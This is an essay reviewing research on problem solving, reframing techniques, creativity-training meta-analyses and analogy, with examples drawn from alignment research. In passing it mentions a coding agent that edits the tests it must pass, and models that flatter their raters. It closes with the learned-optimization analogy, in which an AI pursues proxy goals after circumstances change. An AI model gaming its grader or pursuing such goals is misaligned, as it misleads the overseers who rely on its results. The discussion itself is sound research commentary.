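Hong and Page are best known for the bolder claim that a randomly chosen group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. In their 2004 simulation, 2,000 points sit on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A searcher has three jump lengths of up to 12 points and moves whenever a jump lands on a higher value. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher value. Over 50 trials, the ten searchers with the best individual scores averaged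 92.56 as a group, while ten randomly chosen searchers averaged 94.53. The best searchers tended to have similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

The searchers in this simulation all described the problem the same way, arranging the points in the same order, and differed only in their jumps. Hong and Page mention similar results from separate simulations in which the perspectives varied.

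They also offered a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, but that whenever one solver is stuck, another can make progress. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample in which two solutions tie, so a solver can move between them without improving anything. Thompson argued that ruling out ties makes the theorem trivial. If there are six kinds of solver, a random group of fifty will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the best solution. But the best fifty out of 10,000 solvers will almost certainly all be copies of the single best kind, which sometimes fails. The theorem thus compares the whole population with one solver working alone.

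Page and Kuehn published replies. According to Grim, Singer and colleagues' *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), the replies show that the problem with ties is easy to fix and that the other objections do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. Grim and colleagues also repeated the simulation on 1,000 random rings, and random groups won on 97.6% of them.

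Thompson also argued that the simulation's result came from randomness, which often improves algorithms. In Thompson's runs, groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than a typical random group. But the score compares jumps position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same jumps. When Grim and colleagues chose groups that covered as many different jumps as possible, those groups clearly beat random ones. This is good evidence that variety, rather than randomness, was responsible.

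The simulation is still a poor guide to choosing a team. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) found that in nearly half of the cases the random group had all twelve possible jumps among its members, so it could check everything within reach. Ability also had little chance to matter, because the values were random and jumps that worked well on one ring gave no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that the "best" searchers were merely the luckiest.

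Grim and colleagues then made nearby points similar in value, so that a searcher could improve by small steps. Success on one of these smoother rings did predict success on another, and once the rings were more than moderately smooth, the best performers beat the random groups. Their lead was small (0.760 against 0.756 in one case), and random groups did better again when searchers could use a wider range of jumps.

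Smoothness depends on the description, because reordering the ideas can change whether neighboring ones are similar. Under a good description, a small change to a decent idea usually produces another decent idea, and experience with one problem is useful on the next. The dispute gives no general reason to prefer varied teams to expert ones, but searchers who get stuck in different places can still help each other.

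### The cost of testing more ideas

The model doesn't penalize searchers for testing more ideas. Thompson notes that the best possible searcher in the simulation would check every point. The ring of eight ideas has the same weakness. Suppose a searcher starts at *a*, gets stuck at *b*, switches orders and moves to *f*. By the time the searcher confirms that *f* has no better neighbour in either order, they have tested all eight ideas. Alternating between orders can save effort only when there are far more ideas than anyone could test.

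The time needed to test an idea varies enormously in alignment research. For the automated researchers of Chen and colleagues, testing twenty extra ideas would take only about ten hours of training. If each trial instead takes a team three months, the team will never test most of the extra ideas. It then needs a quick way to discard ideas without testing them, and mistakes at that stage can cancel the benefit of generating more.

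A new description also takes effort to explain. Hong and Page leave communication out of their model, but they expect people with different perspectives to have trouble understanding each other's solutions. They suggest that firms might therefore hire people who share a perspective but use different heuristics. That would make discussion easier, though it could leave the team with the same blind spots.

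### When nobody can tell which idea is better

The Hong-Page theorem also assumes that all solvers share the same correct ranking of the solutions. Romaniega (2023) shows in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that, under the theorem's assumptions, the random group always ends up agreeing unanimously on the right answer, and doubts that this is realistic.

A single misjudgement can undo the benefit of a second description. Suppose the searcher on the ring thinks *f* is worth 4 instead of 9. The second order still puts *f* beside *b*, but the searcher passes over it and always finishes at *g*. If the searcher's judgements were unrelated to true value, the final idea would be worth about 4.6 on average, the mean of all eight ideas, no matter how many orders they tried.

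Two researchers may keep undoing each other's choices if one ranks methods by a benchmark and the other by an audit. Chen and colleagues found that these two measures can favour different methods against sycophancy.

Poor judgement also shrinks the gain from a varied set of ideas, because a team can expect only a fraction *r* of the best idea's lead over an average idea, where *r* is the correlation between judged and true quality. With nine independent ideas and an *r* of 0.25, the expected gain is 0.37 SD, compared with 0.42 SD for three independent ideas and an *r* of 0.5. A team that judges this poorly gains more from doubling the accuracy of its judgements than from tripling the number of its ideas.

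A new description of a problem can still be useful when nobody can rank the remedies, because it may predict something the old one doesn't. For example, Yang and colleagues could test whether preference training was the main cause of flattery without deciding which remedy was best.

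## Reframing procedures and checklists in human experiments

A better description of a problem can lead to better ideas, but someone who is stuck may not think of a better description unaided. Engineers, teachers and psychologists have written many procedures to help people find one. A few clearly work on the kind of task they were designed for. There is much less evidence that these procedures improve ideas in open-ended work, and hardly any of it comes from working scientists.

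### Describing parts without their function

The psychologist Tony McCaffrey designed the generic parts technique to overcome functional fixedness, the difficulty people have in seeing a new use for a familiar object. A person breaks each object in the problem into parts. For each part, they ask whether it can be broken down further and whether its description implies a use. If the description implies a use, they replace it with one that doesn't.

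In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Stumped by a Problem?*, someone has to join two steel rings into a figure of eight with only a candle and a match. Melted wax is too weak to hold the rings. The word "wick" suggests burning, but a wick is also a string, which can tie the rings together. In another problem, described in Scientific American's *Rethinking Labels Boosts Creativity*, people have to build an electrical circuit, but the wires supplied are too short. Those who renamed the shaft of a screwdriver a "four-inch length of metal" realised that it could bridge the gap.

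In *Innovation Relies on the Obscure*, McCaffrey (2012) reports that people trained in the technique solved 67% more problems than a control group. The trained group solved more than 80% of the eight problems, which implies that the control group solved about half. This is a large benefit, but the problems suited the technique because they were insight problems, like the candle-and-rings problem, where the solution depends on an overlooked feature of a supplied object.

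The benefit did not carry over to a more open task in Akao, Yamakawa and Kiyokawa's (2018) *Effectiveness of generic-parts technique in idea generation*. They taught the technique to some of their 94 undergraduates, using a bell as the example, and had the others write down the first word that came to mind for each of 180 words. Everyone then listed unusual uses for an umbrella. The group taught the technique produced fewer ideas than the control group. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because making 180 quick associations could be good practice for listing ideas fast. Fewer ideas also aren't necessarily worse ones. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect the technique to help people who need many ideas rather than one hidden solution.

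McCaffrey makes a much broader claim for the approach. After analysing 1,001 historic inventions, he concluded that every one depended on an obscure feature or function. But an analyst who already knows the solution can probably find a little-noticed feature in any invention. The analysis also had no comparison group of failed inventions, which may have used obscure features just as often.

No one can check all the features of an object. McCaffrey and Spector, in *An approach to human–machine collaboration in innovation*, define a feature as an effect of an interaction between an object and something else. For example, a plastic chair can serve as an oar for a person in a canoe who has lost the real ones. The world has about ten million types of object, and many effects appear only when several objects interact, so a chair has too many possible features to list. The technique helps people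 describe a part, but they have to decide for themselves which parts and interactions deserve attention.

An alignment researcher could try this renaming on a reward model. The name implies a use in training, but a reward model is a network that turns a piece of text into a number. That description might bring to mind other uses, such as sorting a dataset or flagging answers for a second look. It is an open question whether renaming helps with components this abstract, and the earlier finding that functional fixedness played no part in harder mechanical puzzles is a reason for doubt.

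### Checklists of possible changes

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, also published a list of questions for changing an existing idea. In 1971 the educator Bob Eberle arranged similar questions under the acronym SCAMPER: substitute, combine, adapt, modify, put to another use, eliminate and reverse. Someone using SCAMPER tries each change on an existing idea. A researcher studying a model that flatters users might apply "eliminate" by removing the user's opinion from a question before the model answers it.

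The evidence for such checklists is old and thin. *The Effectiveness of Creativity Training* (Scott, Leritz and Mumford, 2004) describes a 1969 experiment in which Warren and Davis asked people to improve a doorknob. People given a checklist of changes, such as altering the shape or rearranging the parts, produced more ideas than those given no training or those given a plain list of creative-thinking techniques. The second comparison suggests that the gain did not come merely from having something to read. However, more ideas may not include a better one. In a 2006 meta-analysis by Ma, SCAMPER ranked as the least effective of twelve kinds of training, but Haase and colleagues point out that this ranking used only four of the 268 effect sizes in the analysis, which is far too few to dismiss the method.

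Shanna Daly, Seda Yilmaz, Colleen Seifert and colleagues developed a longer checklist for engineers by studying award-winning products and the work of practising designers. It has 77 strategies, which they call design heuristics, each on its own card with examples of existing products that use it. The strategies include folding or nesting a product's parts and giving its packaging a function. The designer draws a few cards and tries to apply each to the problem.

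In 2016 they published a comparison of the cards with two other methods. They divided 102 first-year engineering students among the cards, individual brainstorming, and morphological analysis, in which designers split a product into functions, list options for each and combine them. Everyone had 25 minutes for the same design problem. The students who brainstormed produced the most concepts. The concepts from students who used the cards were more practical than those from either other group, and more detailed than the brainstormers'. But judges rated the concepts from all three methods about equally creative. After adjusting for the number of concepts, the researchers also found no significant difference in diversity.

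The comparison is fairer than one with untrained students because every group had a method and the same amount of time. It suggests that the cards help beginners develop an idea, but there is no sign that they lead to more unusual ideas. The cards' inventors also ran the study, and experienced designers may already know most of the strategies.

TRIZ, a Russian acronym for "theory of inventive problem solving", is a more elaborate system that the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller began building in the 1940s from a study of patents. The user describes the problem as a conflict between two features, such as faster acceleration and better fuel economy in a car. As McCaffrey and Spector explain, a table covering 39 features gives principles that might resolve the conflict. One principle is to make a rigid thing movable. For example, an aircraft needs wheels to land, but they cause drag in flight,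 so they retract.

The TRIZ table would be little help here because its features are mostly physical ones, such as weight, speed and strength, but stating the conflict can still be useful. For example, a model should hold to a correct answer when a user disagrees with it, but should also accept a valid correction. Penalising all agreement would improve the first behaviour and worsen the second, and a team that writes down both requirements is less likely to overlook this.

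Kamal Birdi, Desmond Leach and Wissam Magadley reported in 2012 that, among professional engineers at a large engineering company, TRIZ training was associated with better creative problem solving in the short term and more suggestions at work later. In a field study like this, it is hard to separate the effect of the method from the enthusiasm of those who take the course. The course also taught TRIZ as a whole, so the results don't show whether stating problems as conflicts was the useful part.

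### Pólya's questions and when they help

In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya divided problem solving into understanding the problem, making a plan, carrying it out and looking back. He suggested questions to ask at each stage. Several prompt people to restate the problem, solve a simpler version or drop one of the conditions. For example, someone trying to find a formula for any whole number *n* might work out the answers for 1, 2, 3 and 4, then look for a pattern.

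Many teachers taught these questions, with disappointing results. The mathematician Alan Schoenfeld studied why. In an experiment published in 1979, seven university students worked through the same practice problems and saw the same solutions. Four of them also learned the names of five heuristics and saw which one each solution used. During the final test, the experimenter reminded them every few minutes to look at their list. These four improved much more than the other three, who had seen the same heuristics used in the solutions but were not told about them. Seven people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the reminders may have mattered as much as the teaching.

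According to Schoenfeld's later work, one reason a list of questions is seldom enough is that advice such as "solve a simpler problem" covers many different techniques, including trying small values of *n* and replacing a solid with a flat figure. Students have to learn each of these separately and recognise when it applies.

The other reason is that people don't stop to ask the questions. Schoenfeld recorded students working on unfamiliar problems, and in about 60% of the attempts they read the problem, quickly chose an approach and stayed with it until they ran out of time. In his course, he walked around the room and asked students what they were doing, why, and how it would help. By the end, fewer than 20% of attempts followed the old pattern. The course also included a great deal of mathematics, among other things, so the questions can't explain all of the change. But the result fits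 the finding that chess players can believe they are looking for a new move while their eyes stay on the old one. Being interrupted by someone else may help people who have resolved to reconsider their approach but fail to do it on their own.

A mathematics teacher knows which technique will solve the problem and can train students in it beforehand, but perhaps nobody knows which techniques belong on a checklist for alignment research.

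### Checking a judgement by imagining another result

Some procedures change how people judge an idea they already have. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one for and one against. People in this situation usually find more faults in the study that contradicts them, and both sides come away more convinced. Asking students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. The bias did not appear in students who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

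This is unusually good evidence for a perspective-shifting heuristic, because one group got a specific change of viewpoint and another got a plain request for the same outcome. The technique, known as "consider the opposite", has also worked with experts. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price that was too high or too low. The suggestion influenced their valuations much less if they first had to think of reasons it might be wrong.

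Longer lists of reasons can backfire. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways a past event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten saw the actual outcome as more inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty of the task as a sign that there were few alternatives. A team using the technique should therefore ask for two or three good reasons.

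The pre-mortem applies a similar idea to plans. In the psychologist Gary Klein's 2007 version, team members imagine that their project has already failed, and each writes down why before anyone speaks. Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington for the claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes. But that study measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not their accuracy. It also suggested that being certain of the outcome mattered more than placing it in the past.

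In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem on 178 people who assessed a plan for a flu epidemic. The pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. The experiment did not establish whether the plan deserved less confidence, so it does not show that the pre-mortem improved their judgment.

Both procedures might help an alignment team choose among remedies, though neither is meant to produce new ones. The earlier calculations showed that better judgement in this choice can help more than additional ideas. For example, a team pleased with a benchmark result could ask whether it would have trusted the same benchmark if its method had failed. No controlled trial has shown that this leads research teams to choose better methods.

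### The average effect of creativity training

Single experiments can mislead, so pooled results matter more. The largest meta-analysis of creativity training, by Sio and Lortie-Forgues, covers 844 effect sizes from 169 studies with 18,486 participants, and includes only studies that had a control group. Most of the training taught thinking skills, often several techniques at once, so its average effect reflects more than reframing procedures.

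| Studies or method | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| All 169 studies, uncorrected | 0.53 |
| 121 published studies, uncorrected | 0.58 |
| 48 unpublished studies, uncorrected | 0.38 |
| All studies, four corrections for publication bias | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| 19 studies that met three of four quality criteria, uncorrected | 0.28 |
| The same 19 studies, corrected | 0.09 to 0.13 |

The difference between published and unpublished studies is the simplest sign of publication bias. The two kinds of study typically had similar numbers of participants and were about equally likely to use random assignment, an active control group and a test before training, so these features are unlikely to explain the difference.

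Publication bias raises the average result of small studies more than that of large ones, so a gap between the two averages is a second sign of bias. Suppose training truly raises scores by 0.30 SD, and journals publish every study with a statistically significant benefit but only a quarter of the rest. Published studies with 27 people per group, about the usual size in this field, would then average 0.44 SD. Those with 175 people per group would average only 0.33 SD, because their results vary less by chance and most would be significant anyway.

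Sio and Lortie-Forgues found larger effects in less precise studies. This pattern remained after they adjusted for training time and other features, which is evidence against the explanation that participants in small studies received longer or more intensive training. The pattern was statistically significant only among published studies, as we would expect from publication bias.

### How the corrections work

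Some corrections use the difference between small and large studies to estimate what a study of unlimited size would find. In PET, the analyst plots each study's effect against its standard error, which measures how much the result could vary by chance, then extends the trend to a standard error of zero. PEESE, a variant, uses the squared standard error instead. In the invented example above, where the true effect is 0.30, PET gives 0.25 and PEESE gives 0.31.

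Another method, trim-and-fill, adds imaginary studies where small studies with poor results appear to be missing. Sio and Lortie-Forgues added 52, all with negative effects, which lowered the average to 0.30. They got the same figure by averaging only the most precise tenth of the studies, 17 in all. The fourth method combines several models of how publication bias might operate and gives more weight to those that fit the data better. Its estimate was 0.29, though values from zero to 0.48 remained plausible.

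The estimates agree somewhat less closely than the headline range suggests, because that range leaves out the PET estimate. On the real data, PET gave 0.14 and PEESE gave 0.32. Analysts usually prefer PET when its p-value is above 0.10, and here it was 0.103. Sio and Lortie-Forgues chose PEESE because PET tends to underestimate effects when studies vary widely, and because the other methods all gave about 0.30. That choice is reasonable, but the usual rule would have given an estimate less than half as large.

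Correcting for missing studies also does nothing about weak methods in the existing ones. No study met all four quality criteria, which were random assignment of individuals, an active control group, a test before training and a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. In nearly half of the studies, researchers assigned existing groups, such as school classes, to conditions but analysed the pupils as if they had assigned each one individually. The effect of a better teacher in one class could then be mistaken for a benefit of the training.

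The corrected figure of 0.09 to 0.13 for the 19 best studies is the most discouraging result, but it is uncertain because 19 studies provide little data for any correction. Considered separately, random assignment, an active control and a prior test made no significant difference to the results. The estimate may therefore change as better studies appear. To settle the matter, future trials will have to be much bigger than the typical study, which had 53 people in total. A simple comparison needs about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 SD, and about 1,570 per group for an effect of 0.10 SD.

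### Why another meta-analysis found no bias

Haase and colleagues found the same uncorrected average of 0.53 SD but no sign of publication bias. Trim-and-fill added no studies, and a correction for selective publication raised the average slightly. Several differences between the two reviews help explain why their findings on bias differ.

Haase and colleagues had few unpublished results to compare with the published ones, since 80 of their 84 papers came from academic journals. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Sio and Lortie-Forgues found the strongest signs of bias among published studies alone.

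The mix of treatments probably matters more. Over half of the effect sizes Haase and colleagues collected came from short interventions such as meditation, brain stimulation, exercise and drugs. These probably differ in their true effects, which makes a trend across small and large studies harder to see. For example, if several small drug studies found almost nothing, they would fill the gap that trim-and-fill is meant to detect.

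The two reviews also covered different people and periods. Haase and colleagues used studies of adults published since 2000, whereas 44% of the studies in Sio and Lortie-Forgues's review were about children up to the eighth grade, and the oldest dated from 1970. Publication bias could be weaker in the newer adult studies, but their dates give no obvious reason to expect this, because Sio and Lortie-Forgues found no improvement over time in sample size or the other quality criteria.

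For training, the lower estimates are more credible because they draw on 48 unpublished studies and because comparing published with unpublished results does not require a statistical model. An older review by Scott and colleagues gives a similar reason for caution. They found an average effect of 1.00 SD in small studies and 0.35 SD in large ones. They attributed this gap to differences in method but did not test for publication bias.

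Effects also vary widely around these averages. Haase and colleagues report an average effect of 0.61 SD for training in a single method, such as brainstorming or mind-mapping, which is the category closest to a perspective-shifting heuristic. But they estimate that the effect in a new study of this type could lie anywhere from −1.43 to 2.64, so the average is little help in predicting how a particular technique will affect a particular team.

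### Whether the gains carry over to research

Most of these studies measured how well people list ideas on a short test. Of the 169 studies that Sio and Lortie-Forgues reviewed, 111 used only tests of divergent thinking, such as naming unusual uses for an object. Scores on such tests correlate at just 0.17 with real-life creative achievement, according to a review of 70 studies that they cite. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, a gain of 0.30 SD on the test would raise achievement by only about 0.05 SD.

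Workplace studies are more relevant to a research team. *A meta-analysis of creativity training in organizational settings* (McKay, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, 2024) found an average effect of 0.73 SD on learning but 0.34 SD on behaviour at work. The effect on behaviour was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no effect on the job or a useful one. The review found few rigorous studies that measured behaviour after a delay.

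It is also unclear how long the gains last. In the workplace studies, effects averaged 0.86 SD when researchers tested people immediately and 0.40 when they waited. Yet Haase and colleagues found an average effect of 0.74 SD when training was tested more than 100 days later. Both results come from comparing different studies, not from following the same people, and researchers may be more likely to plan a late test for a long and intensive course. Scott and colleagues describe a course lasting several semesters with reported gains up to two years later, but this is weak evidence about a one-hour workshop or a card on a desk. Only 23 of the 169 studies in the largest review tested anyone a second time after a delay.

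Working scientists are almost absent from those 169 studies, only 18 of which involved adults who were not university students. One of the 18, a 1982 experiment by Min Basadur, George Graen and Stephen Green, took place in an industrial research organisation. It tested a complete programme of creative problem solving, in which people learn to find problems, generate ideas and win acceptance for solutions, so any benefit could have come from a part of the programme that did not involve redescribing a problem. More recent reviews do not fill this gap. *Fostering creativity in formal schooling*, for example, covers 101 school studies published between 2005 and 2025, and combines them qualitatively without estimating an average effect.

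Training may also improve only the kind of work that people practised. Scott and colleagues describe a 1996 study by John Baer, who gave students exercises in the imagery and wordplay of poetry. Their poems became more creative than those of a control group, but their stories did not. Scott and colleagues reviewed 70 studies and found that programmes tended to work better when they taught thinking skills through realistic exercises from the relevant field. Both the poetry study and Schoenfeld's work with mathematics students suggest that a general list such as SCAMPER is a poor starting point for alignment researchers. They would probably do better to draw a short set of prompts from past alignment problems, practise using it on several of those problems, and have a colleague interrupt to ask whether anyone is using it.

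## Analogies as a source of ideas

Checklists such as SCAMPER help people change an idea they already have, while analogies help them carry an idea from a familiar source to a new target. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, divides this process into three steps: retrieving a source from memory, mapping it onto the target, and evaluating the result.

Most experiments on these steps used students and short problems. Studies of biologists, designers and management consultants come closer to the conditions of real research, but nobody appears to have run a controlled trial on alignment problems.

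### Mapping relations and checking the result

Gentner's structure-mapping theory, first published in 1983, explains the middle step. It holds that people match the relations between things rather than the things themselves. For example, an atomic nucleus differs greatly from the sun in size and temperature, but in an early model of the atom, electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Each part of the source can correspond to only one part of the target, and when two relations match, the things they connect must also correspond. People also prefer to match relations that belong to a connected system, such as a chain of causes, over separate similarities.

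Mapping produces new ideas when part of the source has no counterpart in the target yet. The person can then guess that the counterpart exists or could be built, which Gentner calls a candidate inference. To evaluate it, they check whether the mapping is consistent and whether the inference fits the known facts about the target and serves their goal.

Irpan and colleagues, for example, drew on computer vision for their consistency training. In the analogy, a picture corresponds to a question, its rotation to an opinion the user adds, and its label to the answer. A cat is still a cat when its picture is rotated, and the candidate inference is that the right answer should likewise stay the same when the user adds an opinion. But a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so some rotations change the correct label. Some opinions should also change the answer, as when a user knows something about their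 own circumstances that the model doesn't. The analogy therefore supports the method only when the opinion carries no information about the answer.

### The radiation problem

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested whether people could use an analogy from a distant field. They gave students a problem devised by Duncker, in which a doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

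Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would explode under a large force, so the general sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays, but the mines threaten the army itself, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around them.

| What the students had | Share who proposed converging rays |
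|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| Three memorised stories, including the general's | 20% of 15 |
| The same stories and a hint that one might help | 92% of 12 |

The groups with stories were small, and the group without a story came from a separate experiment. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives more typical rates of about 10% without a story, 30% with one and 75% after a hint. Bauernschmidt replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

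Students with and without the hint remembered the general's story about equally well, so the difficulty was noticing that it was relevant, which a prompt can help with. However, the hint directed students to three stories, one of which contained the answer. Someone told to "think of an analogy" has no such shortlist, so the experiment is better evidence for suggesting particular sources than for asking people to find their own.

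People left to search their own memory for analogies tend to find cases that are similar on the surface. Gentner describes an experiment in which participants had to argue a point by analogy and had seen a popular film that contained a suitable parallel. When the situation resembled the film on the surface, 70% used it, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched.

A good source can also crowd out other ideas, much as examples do in design experiments. Students who read the general's story proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions to the radiation problem, compared with 2.12 in the group without a story. In another experiment, which shows how a bad source can mislead, students first suggested their own plans for the general. Of the 24 who thought of sending groups down one road in succession, ten later suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with three of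 the other 21. This fails because the rays still harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Some students may have realised this, since the instructions asked for every idea, including those they rejected.

### Comparing two sources

People retrieve and use analogies more successfully after comparing two sources. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983), some students read about both the general and a fire crew that surrounds a blaze, then described what the stories had in common. They solved the radiation problem more often than students who had read one relevant and one irrelevant story, both before and after a hint. Comparing the stories seems to help people form a schema, an abstract description without the soldiers or the fire. Here the schema is that weak forces from several directions can replace one strong force that would do damage on its way. Catrambone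 and Holyoak (1989) found that people who wrote better schemas were more likely to solve the new problem.

The effect also appears in experienced professionals. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, gave 124 management consultants two cases in which negotiators who disagreed about the future signed a contract whose terms depended on the outcome. Half compared the cases, and half studied them one at a time. In a later practice negotiation, 59% of the pairs who compared the cases used such a contract, against 33% of the other pairs. Both groups saw the same material and spent about the same time on it, so extra effort is an unlikely explanation.

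Comparing the cases also helped the consultants recall examples from their own experience. When asked for an example of the same principle, 55% of those who had compared the cases gave one that fully fit, against 35% of the others. This suggests that alignment researchers could compare two failures before looking for an analogy in another field. For example, a model that flatters its raters and a coding agent that edits the tests it must pass both improve their grade by influencing the grader. Describing the problem that way may bring to mind financial auditing, where the company being audited pays the auditor.

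### Analogies in laboratories and design teams

To study analogies as they happened, Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded their meetings (*How scientists think*). At 16 meetings, the scientists made 99 analogies, about six per meeting, and nearly all came from biology. One scientist, for example, compared the Ebola and herpes viruses to decide which was better for studying a particular question. Famous stories of discovery often involve more distant sources, such as August Kekulé's account of finding the ring structure of benzene through a vision of a snake biting its tail. But Dunbar also found that scientists often could not remember the steps by which they had reached a new concept, which is a reason to distrust such stories.

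These scientists were better at retrieval than most participants in laboratory experiments. Dunbar and Blanchette report in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that the scientists often used structural rather than superficial similarities, and that their analogies changed with their goals. But molecular biologists have an unusual advantage. Living things share ancestry, so a mechanism in one organism often exists in another. Alignment researchers have far fewer well-understood neighbouring cases, so they may have to look further away for analogies.

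Researchers disagree about whether distant sources produce better ideas. *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources of inspiration?* (Chan, Dow and Schunn, 2014) examined 2,341 proposals on OpenIDEO, a website where people propose solutions to social and environmental problems. Contributors can cite the sources that inspired them, and an expert panel shortlists the most promising proposals. About 16% of the 707 proposals that cited sources made the shortlist, compared with 8% of the rest. Among those 707, proposals with nearer sources did better. The study counted texts as nearer the more their topics overlapped.

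This is a large study of real problems, but it can't establish cause. People who cite sources may simply work harder, and a panel may find proposals based on nearby sources easier to appreciate. Experiments could settle the question, but most have been too small. Chan and colleagues note that most had 12 or fewer participants per condition, and that of the four with at least 18, two favored distant sources and two went against them. Many experiments lasted under an hour, which leaves little time to adapt an unfamiliar idea. Some researchers think a moderate distance works best.

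Distant analogies may also help indirectly. In *The Impact of Analogies on Creative Concept Generation*, Chan and Schunn (2014) studied a professional design team's conversations and found that after a distant analogy, the team produced ideas faster, but those ideas were more similar to the preceding ones than usual. In a later study of OpenIDEO, Chan and Schunn (2015) found that directly combining distant ideas did not improve proposals on average, but did benefit later proposals that built on them. A team that judges a distant analogy by its first result may therefore give up on it too soon.

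Holyoak and Koh's results illustrate the advantage of near sources. Students had to work out how to mend a light bulb's filament with a laser without breaking the glass. Without any hint, 81% of those who had read about the radiation problem in a textbook three to seven days earlier thought of using several weak lasers, compared with 10% of those with a different textbook. The two problems are so similar that the solution hardly needs adapting. But someone who already knows the obvious similar problems gains little from another one.

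### Searching for sources by computer

A computer can search far more material than a person can remember, but a search for similar words has the same bias towards surface similarity. *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* (Tom Hope, Joel Chan, Aniket Kittur and Dafna Shahaf, 2017) separated a product's purpose from its mechanism. Paid workers marked the words in product descriptions that expressed each one, and a neural network learned to represent the two separately. The system could then search for products with a similar purpose but a different mechanism. People who saw these products before redesigning another one had a higher proportion of good ideas than people who saw products chosen at random or by ordinary text similarity.

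Later systems applied the idea to science. SOLVENT (Chan and colleagues, 2018) matched research papers by purpose, mechanism and findings. In *Augmenting Scientific Creativity with an Analogical Search Engine* (2022), Hyeonsu Kang and colleagues tested a search engine on scientists' own research problems. The scientists had the most success with papers that matched their problem at an intermediate level, which fits the view that moderate distance works best. The study was small, but it is closer to alignment research than most evidence on analogy.

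Separating purpose from mechanism is useful even without special software. A search for "sycophancy in language models" mostly finds papers on that subject. A researcher could instead search for ways to keep an answer stable when the questioner clearly wants a particular one. That description also fits leading questions in courts and opinion surveys, where people have spent decades developing remedies.

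### What language models add

Language models can propose a source and explain the mapping in one reply. Experiments suggest that they do the mapping competently but not exceptionally. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 846 word analogies of the form "king is to queen as man is to what?" that people had already answered. Raters judged how well each answer preserved the relation. Five of the six models scored higher than people on average, but by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

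That advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers. These made up 85% of the models' responses but 64% of people's, and many of the less common human answers were weak, so the models were more consistent. Still, of 1,869 rated answers that only models gave, 217 scored higher than the best human answer to the same problem. Because the researchers supplied the first three words, the task didn't test whether a model can retrieve a useful source for an open research problem.

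A second experiment tested whether supplying a source makes ideas more original. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for products such as backpacks. Half of the people borrowed a property from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus, and the other half started from an unmet user need. The models did both tasks. Borrowing raised the average originality of the human ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 on a five-point scale. The models' ideas were more original than the human ones overall, but borrowing did not make them more original on average.

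The two models with the most original ideas, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, did benefit from distant sources. They gained 0.12 points with the more distant half of the pairings and 0.24 with the most distant tenth. One explanation is that a model already produces moderately distant ideas unaided, so only a remote source adds anything. Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may respond differently.

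People and models also borrowed different things from their sources. Given a pickle as the source for a car, many people suggested bumpy green paint, while a model suggested capsules of brine that seal scratches. Human ideas that transferred more of a source's structure were rated more useful. The most original human ideas based on a source were about as original as the models' best, but 0.81 points less useful. A single researcher scored the structural transfer and members of the public rated the ideas, so it is unclear whether experts judging research proposals would find the same.

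These results suggest using a model to supply sources and spell out the relations, while a researcher checks them. In a 2023 study by Zijian Ding and colleagues, people who received analogies from a language model usually rated them helpful and changed how they described their problem in about 80% of cases, though the new descriptions were not necessarily better. A user may also want to ask for sources from several fields. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods that made the wording of a model's analogies more varied also tended to draw on a wider range of fields.

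### Human evolution as a model of AI training

People can use an analogy to suggest a hypothesis or to argue that it is true. A suggested hypothesis needs only to be worth testing, and the test doesn't depend on how good the analogy was. For the analogy to count as evidence, whatever caused the outcome in the source must also be present in the target, and no other difference between them should reverse the result. Alignment researchers have used analogies to human evolution in both ways.

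*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) compares natural selection to the process that trains an AI system, reproductive success to the training objective, and a human being to the trained system. Selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to want food, sex and status, which used to go along with having descendants. Once contraception was available, many people used it. By analogy, an AI system might learn goals that merely accompany its training objective, and keep pursuing them when circumstances change.

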